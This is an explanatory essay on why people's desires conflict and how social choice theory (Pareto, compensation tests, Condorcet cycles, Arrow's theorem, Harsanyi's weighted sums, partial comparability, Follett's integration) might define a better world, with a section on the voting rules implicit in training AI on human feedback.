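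Chloe's conflict with Ben is over how he lives. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, called desires of this kind external preferences in a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books. An external preference is about which goods and opportunities other people get, while a personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. If she wants to read it, supplying more books can't satisfy them both. Amartya Sen used a case like this to show that letting people decide private matters for themselves can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative.

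Many external preferences are kind. Parents want their children to do well, and people who never swim may want their town to have a pool because they admire athletes. Wanting another person to suffer for its own sake is a much nastier external preference. A violinist who longs to be the best can still hope that her rival is happy, but an envious violinist might hope that her rival breaks a hand. That desire can be satisfied only if the rival is injured. However, not everyone who wants somebody to suffer is cruel. The parents of a murdered child may want the murderer to suffer because they think justice requires it.

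Finally, people may have different ultimate values, meaning they disagree about what is worth wanting for its own sake. Ana thinks it is good that a remote valley is wild, even though nobody will ever visit it. Ben thinks that only people's experiences matter, so he would strip-mine the valley to make everyone's phone slightly cheaper. They could agree on every fact about the valley and the phones and still disagree about mining it. They also don't need to have any view about how the other should live, although ultimate values often lead to such views, as Chloe's faith does.

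### What would end each conflict

In the table, "yes" means that the conflict would survive the change and "no" means that the change would end it.

| Source of conflict | Unlimited resources | Full knowledge | Separate living space | A newly invented option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce means | No | Yes | Yes, unless space is what is scarce | No, if it is a good substitute |
| Differing factual beliefs | Depends | No | Depends | Depends |
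| One indivisible object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Rank and status | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Desires about others' lives | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Desires that others suffer | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Differing ultimate values | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |

The column for resources is the least disputed, but "unlimited" has to be taken literally because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, some desires have no limit. Someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to himself, and two such people would compete however much they had. Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that a thousandfold increase in resources would greatly weaken the motives for fighting over shares. He concedes that the wish for relative status limits this effect and that the wish for power over others remains a problem. More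 resources can also help people whose factual beliefs differ, if they make it possible to try both plans. The researchers could test both treatments this way, but the town couldn't try both of its plans because it has only one dam.

Full knowledge helps with desires about other people's lives when those desires rest on a belief that could be false. If Chloe wants Ben to follow her rule only because she thinks he will otherwise go to hell, learning whether that is true should end the argument. Full knowledge may not change Mr A's mind if he simply finds the book disgusting. A desire for revenge can vanish when people learn that they blamed the wrong man, but a sadist's desire doesn't depend on such a mistake. Whether full knowledge helps with ultimate values depends partly on whether moral realism is true, since only then would there be a fact about the valley's worth for Ana and Ben to discover.

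Separate living space works best for people who only object to what they have to see. Someone who doesn't want to come across pornography in the street can live where there is none on display, but this wouldn't satisfy someone who wants nobody to look at it, even at home. Separation can also satisfy some desires for rank. Two towns can each have a best violinist, and both violinists may be happy until one wants to be the best in the country. Distance protects a sadist's victim but leaves the sadist frustrated, so the conflict continues after the harm has stopped, though few people would mind that. In the conflict over ultimate values, Ana could keep the valleys in her own part of the world wild, but she would still consider the valleys that Ben mined a loss.

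The last column is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can survey options that don't exist yet, and some thinkers believe every conflict can be solved. If two desires are incompatible, an invention can only offer people something they are willing to accept instead, or show that they never wanted quite what they said. A perfect copy of a Rembrandt painting would satisfy an owner who likes looking at it, but not one who wants the canvas Rembrandt touched. Similarly, a lifelike robot that screamed might satisfy a sadist who enjoys the spectacle, but not one who wants a real person to be in pain.

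### Whether some desires should not count

Several philosophers have proposed leaving certain desires out when we judge whether a world is better. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) illustrates why with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority is present. Utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare and aim for the largest total, might count driving the minority out as an improvement. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such examples are unrealistic, since no actual Nazis had desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering.

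Chang answers that the desires need not be strong if enough people have them. If each victim loses a thousand times as much as each persecutor gains, persecution raises the total once there are more than a thousand persecutors for every victim. If we gave the persecutors' desires a tenth of their normal weight, the threshold would rise to ten thousand. We could rule out persecution by a majority of any size only by giving these desires no weight.

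John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, accepted part of this. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he argues that the final test of what is good for someone must be their own true preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. But true preferences can still be vicious, so Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that utilitarian duties come from general goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. A malicious man remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", because his hostile preferences are excluded.

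This is persuasive about sadism but less so about resentment. People who resent a landlord for cheating them are not obviously in the same position as people who enjoy hurting cats. To tell them apart, we would have to judge whether the resentment is justified, and we can't do that by goodwill alone. Harsanyi admits this gap. He mentions an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and says that a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward.

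Dworkin excludes far more. He discusses Sweatt, a black applicant whom the University of Texas Law School rejected in 1945 because state law admitted only whites. An official who wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible might have defended the rejection, since most Texans probably preferred segregation. Dworkin thinks adding up preferences appeals to us because it seems to treat people as equals, since each person's chance of getting what he wants depends on how much he wants it and how many others want the same. But if we count external preferences, his chance also depends on whether other people respect or like him. Dworkin therefore excludes all external preferences, including kind ones.

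Dworkin describes counting kind external preferences as a form of double counting. Suppose a town can afford either a pool or a theatre. Forty people want to go to the theatre, thirty want to swim, and another twenty don't swim but like to see athletes encouraged. The pool wins by fifty to forty, although more people would use the theatre. Dworkin thinks each swimmer benefits from somebody else's preference as well as his own, but each resident has still voted only once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out the twenty would be undercounting, because it ignores something they want. Chang agrees that the charge convinces only those who have already decided, on other grounds, that external preferences shouldn't count.

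Chang also discusses a later argument of Dworkin's. A Nazi thinks that Jews should get less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences matter equally, so they must regard the Nazi's theory as false, and Dworkin thinks it inconsistent for them to help put it into effect. Chang replies that utilitarians can think a man's theory false and still count his desire without strict contradiction. But they would be in a strange position, since they would be sacrificing people's personal interests to a doctrine they reject, merely because it was popular.

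Excluding every external preference also has a drawback. Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, wrote to the magazine that arguments for charity and welfare programmes must depend on external preferences too. Chang gives the example of environmentalists who enjoy recycling because of their moral convictions. Dworkin would discount even personal preferences that grow out of external ones, so a planner who followed him would ignore the recyclers' satisfaction, see only wasted effort, and have some reason to discourage it. Chang therefore proposes a narrower rule that counts moral views when they shape how people want to live themselves, but not when they are demands about how others should live.

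All these proposals face the objection that they rely on a standard that does not come from people's desires. Harsanyi's standard is goodwill, and Dworkin's is equal concern and respect. Dworkin is open about relying on one. He allows what he calls ideal arguments, which hold that a more equal society is better even if its citizens would prefer inequality, and these would give him an answer to Winger. Robert Goodin, whom Chang quotes, tries to avoid the objection by saying that the exclusions follow from the decision to add up people's preferences. But that decision already assumes that everyone counts equally, which the Nazi never agreed to.

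But people who count every desire also rely on a standard, which is that a desire's source makes no difference to its importance. J. J. C. Smart took this view when he denied that any pleasure is bad in itself, even a sadist's. Ben and Chloe could disagree about this standard too. So there seems to be no neutral way to work out what would be better from what people want, and the objection counts against Harsanyi and Dworkin only if they claimed to have found one.

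On the island, if we ignored Chloe's feelings about the others' land and asked only about her own third, her score for the Split might rise from 3 to 7, and the Split would look like an easy choice. But Chloe would be just as unhappy there as before. Leaving a desire out of the calculation settles whose side to take in a conflict, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

### How one dispute can mix several kinds

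Most real disputes combine several of these conflicts. In another of Stevenson's examples, a union and a company want different wages, but they may also disagree about how fast the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. One might fear, for example, that families will press old people to die, while the other thinks safeguards will prevent this. Good evidence about the effects of legalisation could lead them to agree.

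Some people support euthanasia because they have watched someone die in pain in a hospital that was short of nurses and good pain relief. Their disagreement with its opponents is partly about scarce resources, and some of them might drop it if every patient had excellent care. Other conflicts arise because one person has a desire about another person's life. A daughter may want her father to live as long as possible although he wants to die. More money for the hospital won't reconcile them, but a drug that relieved his pain and left him alert might, if pain is his only reason for wanting to die.

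Someone who believes that nobody may intentionally end an innocent life, even their own, disagrees with the father about ultimate values. Such a person would object to a painless and freely chosen death even if every hospital had enough nurses and no family ever pressured anyone.

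## Defining a better world from everyone's preferences

People who disagree about euthanasia still have to live under one law about it, and the settlers have to do something with their island. So even where nobody can remove a conflict, it would help to have a rule that turns each person's preferences into a social ranking, a single ordering of the possible worlds. "Better overall" could then mean "higher in the social ranking". Economists have proposed several such rules. Those with the weakest assumptions leave most worlds unranked, while those that rank every world need assumptions that many people would reject.

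### Unanimity

The Pareto criterion ranks one world above another only if moving to it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. No move between the settlers' four plans is a Pareto improvement, so the criterion does not rank any of the four above another. Economists would call each plan Pareto efficient, since none of the others is a Pareto improvement on it.

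Efficiency in this sense is a weak standard. If three people find a cake and two of them eat half each, the result is efficient, because the third can have a slice only if one of the others has less. For the same reason, a world in which one person owned everything could be efficient.

Hardly any real policy is a Pareto improvement. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846, bread became cheaper but landowners lost money. The blog essay *Welfare economics* notes that even the classical argument for free trade fails the test, and quotes the economist John Hicks's worry that so much caution would be "very conducive to the euthanasia of our science". In a large country, somebody will object to almost any policy. The criterion also counts desires about others' lives, so a public library is not a Pareto improvement if one man hates the thought of his neighbours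 reading novels.

When everyone agrees, it seems perverse to overrule them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that only someone who wanted to deny people whatever they want could dispute this. There are a few awkward cases, such as two men who both prefer a duel to an apology because each is certain he will win. Their agreement depends on at least one of them being wrong. Another is Amartya Sen's paradox, in which unanimity clashes with letting people decide private matters for themselves. But the main problem with unanimity is that it is rare.

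### Compensation

In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod argued that repealing the Corn Laws had benefited the community as a whole. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* explains that Harrod had to assume landowners and bread-eaters counted equally in some sense, and that Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for assuming this. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that seemed to avoid the problem, and Hicks took it up the same year. On their view, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. To apply the test, we only need to know whether that compensation is possible, so we don't have to compare one person's feelings with another's.

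Suppose Ben would pay up to 700 gold coins to move from the Wilderness to the Split, Ana would accept the move for 300, and Chloe would accept it for 100. The move passes, because Ben could compensate them both for 400 coins, 300 less than his limit. But the table of scores doesn't show what anybody would pay. If Chloe thinks no amount of money could make up for what would go on across the boundary, the move fails however much Ben gains.

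Kaldor did not require the gainers to pay. He thought that whether the landowners should get compensation was a political question on which an economist could hardly give an opinion. This makes the test hard to accept as a definition of a better world. If Ben pays, nobody is worse off, and the move and the payment together are an ordinary Pareto improvement, which needs no new test. If he keeps his money, Ana and Chloe are worse off, even though he could have compensated them. A defender might reply that a country makes many such changes, so people who lose from one will probably gain from another. That may be true of people in similar circumstances, but not of a family that repeatedly lives where new motorways are built. The amount people would pay also depends on their wealth, so a rich man may offer more for a sea view than a poor family can offer for a doctor.

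The test also has a logical fault, which Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941. Suppose Ana and Ben can build either a boat or an oven, with these results:

| | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 2 fish | 1 loaf |
| Oven | 1 fish | 2 loaves |

Ana prefers a fish to a loaf and Ben prefers a loaf to a fish, but both would rather have one of each than two of their favourite. With the boat, Ana has two fish and Ben has one loaf. If they switch to the oven, Ana has one fish and Ben has two loaves. Ben could then give Ana his extra loaf. She would have one of each, which she prefers to two fish, and he would still have one loaf, so the switch is an improvement. If they switch back, Ana could give Ben her extra fish. He would have one of each, which he prefers to two loaves, and she would still have one fish, as she did with the oven. So switching back is also an improvement, and each plan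 is better than the other.

Scitovsky rightly called such a result absurd. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes his remedy, which is to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. Under this rule, neither the boat nor the oven is better. Paul Samuelson thought the remedy still too lax, because it depends only on how people happen to share things out in the two situations. He proposed counting a change as an improvement only if, for every way of dividing up what the old situation provides, some division of what the new one provides would make everyone better off. Few changes could pass, and even those that did might leave someone worse off, because the better division might never be carried out.

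Economists who advise on real projects usually estimate how much money the gainers could give up without being worse off than before, subtract what the losers would need in compensation, and recommend the project if the result is positive. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that this method can also approve both a change and its reversal. Later work found that it generally will if the change affects relative prices and people respond by buying more of what has become cheaper. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* notes that lawyers and philosophers have used the possibility of reversals to attack cost-benefit analysis in general. That criticism seems too broad for projects like a bypass, which hardly changes any prices. It is much stronger when the method is used to compare whole worlds, because timber, land and quiet would have very different prices in the Wilderness and in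 the City, if they had prices at all.

### Majority voting

The settlers could vote on each pair of plans. The Wilderness would beat the City with votes from Ana and Chloe, the City would beat the Congregation with votes from Ana and Ben, and the Congregation would beat the Wilderness with votes from Ben and Chloe. These results form a cycle, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each settler does. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

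Adding the Split doesn't help. It beats the City and the Congregation but loses to the Wilderness, which Ana and Chloe prefer, so every plan still loses to some other plan. If the settlers vote on two plans and then put the winner against a third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. Starting with the Wilderness against the City leads to the Congregation, while starting with the City against the Congregation leads to the Wilderness.

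Majority voting does not always produce cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa Bear wants it as hot as possible, Mama Bear wants it as cold as possible, and Baby Bear wants it warm but prefers hot to cold. Each bear likes the porridge less the further its temperature is from his or her favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these along one common line, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. The winner is the middle voter's favourite, in this case warm porridge.

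Many political disputes, such as how much to spend on a road, are roughly like this, but the island dispute is not. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's three rankings do not fit a single line, however we arrange the options. We could line up the plans from the wildest to the most built up, but Chloe isn't ranking them by how built up they are. Some evidence suggests that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to a common line, even when they still disagree about which point on it is best.

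Majority voting also doesn't measure how much people care. Chloe's scores for the Wilderness and the Split differ by one point and Ben's differ by seven, but their votes count equally.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and a cleverer method would do better. Earlier writers had examined voting methods one at a time. Arrow, who was still a graduate student, instead listed what a good method should do and asked which methods do it. In their modern form, his conditions are:

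1. Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever people prefer, as long as each of them can rank the options consistently, perhaps with ties.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every preference between two options becomes society's preference, whatever the others want.
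5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that if there are three or more options and a finite number of people, no method meets all five conditions.

We can see why by leaving out the Split and supposing that the settlers have a method that meets every condition except, perhaps, the ban on dictators. First, anyone who can win one contest alone can win them all. Suppose the social ranking puts the Wilderness above the Congregation when Ana prefers it that way and the other two disagree. Now suppose Ana ranks the Wilderness first, the Congregation second and the City last, while Ben and Chloe both put the Congregation first. The social ranking puts the Wilderness above the Congregation because Ana wins that contest, and the Congregation above the City because everyone agrees on that. So it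 must put the Wilderness above the City. We haven't assumed anything about how Ben and Chloe rank the Wilderness against the City, and by independence only people's rankings of those two matter, so Ana gets her way on that pair whatever the others think. Repeating the argument gives her every other pair, which makes her a dictator. The same argument shows that two people who can win one contest together can win them all together.

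It remains to show that somebody must win a contest alone. Suppose Ana and Ben get their way whenever they agree, and the settlers have their actual rankings. Ana and Ben both prefer the City to the Congregation, so the social ranking puts the City higher. If it also puts the Wilderness above the Congregation, Ana has won alone, since Ben and Chloe both prefer the Congregation. Otherwise, the City is above the Congregation and the Congregation is at least level with the Wilderness, so the City is above the Wilderness. Only Ben prefers that, so Ben has won alone. Since somebody wins alone in either case, the island has a dictator.

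So far we have assumed that some pair of settlers gets its way whenever both agree. By weak Pareto, all three settlers get their way when they all agree. We can split the three into one and two, and by the same reasoning we used to split the pair, either the one gets their way alone or the two get their way whenever they agree.

The rankings that force a voting method to have a dictator are the same ones that make majority voting cycle. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, bases a proof on this connection, showing how to find a set of preferences that leads any non-dictatorial method to a contradiction. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) takes D'Antoni's result to mean that the problem Condorcet found in majority voting occurs in every method that meets Arrow's other conditions.

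Arrow's theorem leaves open which of its conditions we should give up, and Arrow described the conditions as value judgements. Some political theorists, following William Riker, therefore go too far when they conclude that "the will of the people" is an illusion. The physicist David Deutsch also objects that Arrow's framework takes the list of options as fixed.

The settlers might reject the first condition, since they have only one set of preferences and don't need a method that works for others. Ian Little made a similar objection in 1952, arguing that if tastes change, we have a new world and a new ranking, which needn't resemble the old one in any particular way. Rejecting the condition avoids the theorem, but it doesn't help the settlers choose. Once we drop every condition that connects their actual preferences with other possible ones, the main condition left is unanimity. There is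 no pair of plans for which all the settlers prefer the same one, so all 24 ways to rank the four plans without ties are still possible.

They could also relax the second condition and let society be indifferent between the first and second options, and between the second and third, while preferring the first to the third. Allan Gibbard showed that every method this allows, if it keeps Arrow's other conditions, gives each member of some group a veto. If the group includes everyone, the method more or less requires unanimity again, and if it is smaller, the people outside it have reason to complain.

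Independence is the condition people most often give up. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed scoring each option by its place in each person's ranking. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the Wilderness and the Split get five points each, and the City and the Congregation get four. Now suppose Chloe moves the Split below the City. The City gains a point and ties with the Wilderness, although nobody has changed how they rank the City against the Wilderness.

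Borda's method also rewards lying. Under the original rankings, Chloe could break the tie in favour of the Wilderness, which she prefers to the Split, by pretending that the Wilderness is her favourite. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people.

Still, independence is less obviously right than the other conditions. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would have required the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore where voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Yet someone who ranks Gore first, Nader second and Bush third may well care more about the choice between Gore and Bush than someone who ranks Nader last. If this is why Borda's method is attractive, asking people how much they care would be more direct.

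### Adding up the scores

The settlers have already answered that question with their scores from 0 to 10. The Wilderness, the City and the Congregation total 14 each and the Split totals 17, so the Split wins, although Chloe hates it.

But suppose Chloe's feelings are twice as strong as her neighbours', so that she scores as 5 what they would score as 10. Doubling her scores gives the Wilderness 18, the City 14, the Split 20 and the Congregation 24. The Congregation now wins, although nobody's ranking has changed. To trust the original totals, we have to know that one of Chloe's points is worth as much as one of Ana's. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from a change than another loses.

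Robbins doubted that such judgements could be scientific. In a 1938 article he retold the story of a Brahmin who, on hearing that everyone's happiness should count equally, replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but did not see what observation could refute him. Arrow went further and thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Sen later proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare one person's measurements with another's.

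People make these comparisons every day. A mother with one plaster gives it to the child with the bleeding knee, not the one who wants it for his teddy bear. Robbins could accept this and still say that the mother cannot prove the Brahmin wrong.

The best-known argument for adding up scores comes from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), which uses gambles to give the scores a meaning. Ana scores the Wilderness 10, the Split 7 and the Congregation 0. Her 7 then means she would be just as happy to have the Split as to take a gamble with a 70% chance of the Wilderness and a 30% chance of the Congregation. Numbers that describe a person's choices among gambles in this way are called utilities.

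Harsanyi's theorem has three assumptions. Each person's preferences among gambles are consistent enough to have utilities. Society's preferences among gambles are too. And if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. It follows that the social value of any prospect is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

social value = *a* × Ana's utility + *b* × Ben's utility + *c* × Chloe's utility

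Roughly, the weighted sum follows because the third assumption makes the social value of a prospect depend only on how much utility each person gets. If a coin toss decides between two worlds, each person's utility is the average of their utilities in those worlds, and the social value is the average of the two social values. A formula that always preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

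The theorem doesn't fix the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. If we doubled all Chloe's utilities, they would describe the same choices among gambles, so her choices can't show which set of numbers to use. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that the theorem therefore allows some people's utilities to count for more than others'. We could assume that everyone counts equally, but Harsanyi thought he could do without a further ethical assumption. He imagined someone choosing a society in which they would have an equal chance of being put in each person's place, and argued that a rational chooser would pick the society with the highest average utility. But the chooser would have to decide how much worse it is to be Chloe under the Split than to be Ana under the Congregation, and Robbins doubted that anyone could make that comparison scientifically.

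People also dispute the assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society may reasonably care about how it makes a decision. If two patients need the same dose of medicine and would gain equally from it, the equally weighted sum is the same whether we toss a coin or simply choose one of them. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both patients a chance. Another objection is that utilities measure people's attitudes to risk as well as how much they want things. Ana may score the Split at 7 partly because she hates gambling, and her dislike of gambling doesn't obviously make the Split a better world.

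We could try to avoid the problem by putting everyone on the same scale, with each person's favourite plan at 10 and their least favourite at 0. Then it doesn't matter whether Chloe starts with a scale that goes up to 10 or 20. This gives everyone the same influence in one sense, but it assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. A man who barely cares where the new hospital goes would have as much say as a woman whose life depends on it.

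The result also depends on which options are on the list, including options that nobody wants. Suppose somebody suggests letting a navy use the island for target practice. Ben and Chloe score this plan at 2. Ana thinks it is as far below the Congregation as the Congregation is below the Wilderness. Her scale now runs from the Wilderness at 10 to the navy at 0, which puts the Congregation at 5, the City at 7 and the Split at 8.5. The Congregation's total rises to 19 and the Split's only to 18.5, so the Congregation wins.

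Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki suggest having people grade the options in ordinary words, such as "good" or "poor", and ranking the options by roughly the middle grade each one gets. This method meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. If we treat the settlers' scores as grades, the Split's middle grade is 7 and every other plan's is 4. But Balinski and Laraki insist that people must share a common language of grades. If we double Chloe's scores again, the Wilderness gets a middle grade of 8 and beats the Split. When people may have very different ideas of what counts as "good", a theorem much like Arrow's applies to grades too.

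### The voting rule inside AI training

Companies that train an AI on human feedback also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. They train a second model on the choices annotators make between pairs of answers, and the AI learns to maximise the single score this model produces. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that pooling everyone's choices largely sidesteps the problem of combining conflicting preferences, and can give minorities too little weight. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on which voting rule companies use, intentionally or not, when they pool these choices.

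The scoring model usually assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead has a 73% chance. This would make sense if every answer had one true quality that annotators perceive with some error. If annotators want different things, the scores can't fit all their choices, and training finds the scores that fit best. If there is plenty of data and the model can give each answer any score, the best fit makes each answer's average predicted chance of being preferred equal to how often people actually prefer it. Answers with higher scores have higher averages, so the model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a random alternative, which is Borda's rule.

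If Ana, Ben and Chloe were the annotators and their plans were the answers, the Wilderness and the Split would each win five of their nine comparisons, and the other two plans would each win four. These two leading plans would get the same score, although the Split has three more points in total, because comparisons record which plan each settler prefers but not by how much. Some companies first reduce each comparison to the answer the majority preferred. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. On the island, the Wilderness and the Split also tie under Copeland's rule.

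Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This is an advantage if the aim is to offend nobody, but critics complain that it rewards blandness.

It is also sensitive to near-copies. With only the Wilderness, the City and the Congregation, each plan wins half its comparisons. Suppose someone adds a second City that differs only in its street lamps, so that settlers are evenly split between the two Cities. The Wilderness now wins five comparisons out of nine, each City wins an average of 4.5, and the Congregation wins four. The Wilderness is ahead only because most settlers prefer it to a city, and it is now compared with two of them. This matters for AI because language models produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Researchers have found a remedy, which is to give less weight to answers that resemble many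 others, but somebody still has to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as copies.

A more surprising failure is that the scoring model can contradict a unanimous preference. It calculates scores from features that many answers share, so changing one answer's score changes others. Researchers have proved that even when every annotator prefers answer A to answer B, a simple model of this kind can score B higher, because this lets it fit the remaining comparisons more closely. Others have extended the result to more complex models. Annotators are rarely unanimous, but every standard voting rule respects their preference when they are.

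Even with only two answers, comparisons generally cannot show which one would give people more total welfare, because very different strengths of preference can produce the same percentages. The research measures the resulting loss as the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare that the trained AI provides, in the worst case consistent with the data. Let η be how sharply people's choices respond to differences in how much they like two answers. For large η, the worst-case ratio for ordinary training is at least about η and at most some multiple of η². No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Even these guarantees require assuming that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1, which is another way of putting people on a common scale.

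One method, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach η/2. It drops the single score and looks for a mixture of answers that would do at least as well as any other mixture in contests decided by the annotators' preferences. When those preferences form a cycle, the AI gives different answers at different times. On the island, the method would give the Wilderness, the Split and the Congregation a one-third chance each. It would give the City no chance, because the Split beats the City and does at least as well against the other two plans. A chatbot can vary its answers each time it is asked, but the settlers would draw lots once and live with the result, and Ben might ask why his favourite plan was left out of the draw.

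Companies could also ask each annotator for two comparisons instead of one. Under fairly mild assumptions, that is enough to work out how different kinds of preference are distributed in the population. A company could then aim for any definition of social welfare, but it would have to choose one. Suppose one answer gives two people a utility of 2 each, and another gives one of them 3 and the other 1. The answers tie if we add the utilities, but if we multiply them, which favours equality, the first scores 4 and the second 3.

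Wojtowicz and colleagues propose making this choice openly. They cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using a weighted sum, and show how to find the AI behaviour that maximises it, if necessary with a limit on how much any person or group may lose. The user of the method has to supply the weights. They illustrate the method with people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find similar hidden choices in systems that run auctions or rank search results, where the formula a system learns to optimise acts as a rule for combining people's preferences.

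### How far rough comparisons go

Refusing to compare people's welfare at all is as extreme as claiming to compare it exactly. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen discusses the story that Nero enjoyed himself playing his fiddle while Rome burned and the other Romans suffered. We can say that the fire reduced Rome's total welfare if we rule out extreme comparisons, such as one in which Nero's pleasure outweighed the whole city's misery. We don't need to know exactly how his pleasure compares with each person's suffering. Sen called this partial comparability. One world ranks above another if its total welfare is larger under every comparison we consider reasonable. If reasonable comparisons give different results, we leave the two worlds unranked.

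This lets the settlers rank more plans than unanimity did. If they agree that nobody's points are worth more than 1.4 times anybody else's, the Split has the largest total whatever the exact figures are. If the limit is 1.6, the Split still beats the Wilderness and the City, but it may lose to the Congregation. The other three plans tie when everyone's points are equal, so even a little uncertainty leaves them unranked against one another. Rough comparisons are also enough to rank worlds that differ in agony or hunger, since hardly anyone's convenience could plausibly outweigh those. A partial ranking therefore requires little precision, and it covers many of the cases that people care about most.

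Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much we know about the people concerned. A superintelligence that understood the settlers' minds might tell whether Chloe feels things twice as strongly as Ben or only describes them more dramatically. Robbins's doubt would then matter less, at least for facts about feelings.

But suppose the superintelligence reports that Chloe's feelings are twice as strong. The Congregation now has the largest total, 24 against the Split's 20, but it leaves Ana with 0, whereas everyone gets at least 6 under the Split. Someone who wants the most total satisfaction will choose the Congregation, while someone who cares most about whoever is worst off, as the philosopher John Rawls did, will choose the Split. They disagree even though they know the same facts and accept the same comparisons between people. To rank the two plans,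 the settlers have to decide how far a large gain to one of them can justify a loss to another, and they can't work that out from their preferences among the plans. They could vote on it, but they would first need to agree on how to count the votes.

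## Whether creativity can dissolve a conflict of desires

Ana, Ben and Chloe would not have to agree on how to count votes if somebody thought of a fifth plan that each of them preferred to the four they have thought of so far. Some writers believe people in conflict can often find an option that suits everyone, and a few believe such an option always exists. If those few are right, "a better world" could mean one that everybody would come to prefer, and a machine that invented faster than people do could help them reach it.

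### The want behind the demand

The management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, distinguished three ways of dealing with a conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up part of what it wants so that both can continue their work. In integration, the two sides find a solution that satisfies both desires, and neither sacrifices anything.

Follett's example comes from a small room in the Harvard library, where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her, and the other reader wanted more air and did not care which window it came through. Leaving the first window half open would have been a compromise, with some of the draught and some of the stuffiness.

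The window could not be both open and shut, so the two demands could not both be met. But each demand was only a means to something else, and one reader could have fresh air without the other sitting in a draught. Integration therefore takes some honesty, because the readers have to find out what each demand was for. They can then look beyond the two original options for anything that would bring in air without blowing on Follett. This takes some invention, since somebody has to think of the next window, a screen or a different chair.

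Follett thought that ordinary bargaining discourages honesty. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid girls in the industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could expect to get that all at once, so the employers did not learn what the girls thought they ought to have. Follett advised people to say openly what they want and to break a dispute into parts. She warned that people sometimes hide their real motives and sometimes don't know them.

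She also thought that compromises tend not to last, because each side still wants what it gave up and will sooner or later try to get it. She did not hope for a world without conflict, because she thought conflict could be useful if it led people to invent something. She compared it to friction, which engineers spend much of their time reducing but which a locomotive needs in order to move.

The library was an easy case because the next room happened to be empty. In the wage dispute, the girls may have really wanted more money, and the employers may have wanted to keep it. A new machine that let each girl make more in a day might have satisfied both, but there was no guarantee that anyone would invent it. Follett claimed only that people could "often" integrate where they now compromise, and she did not deny that life contains tragedy.

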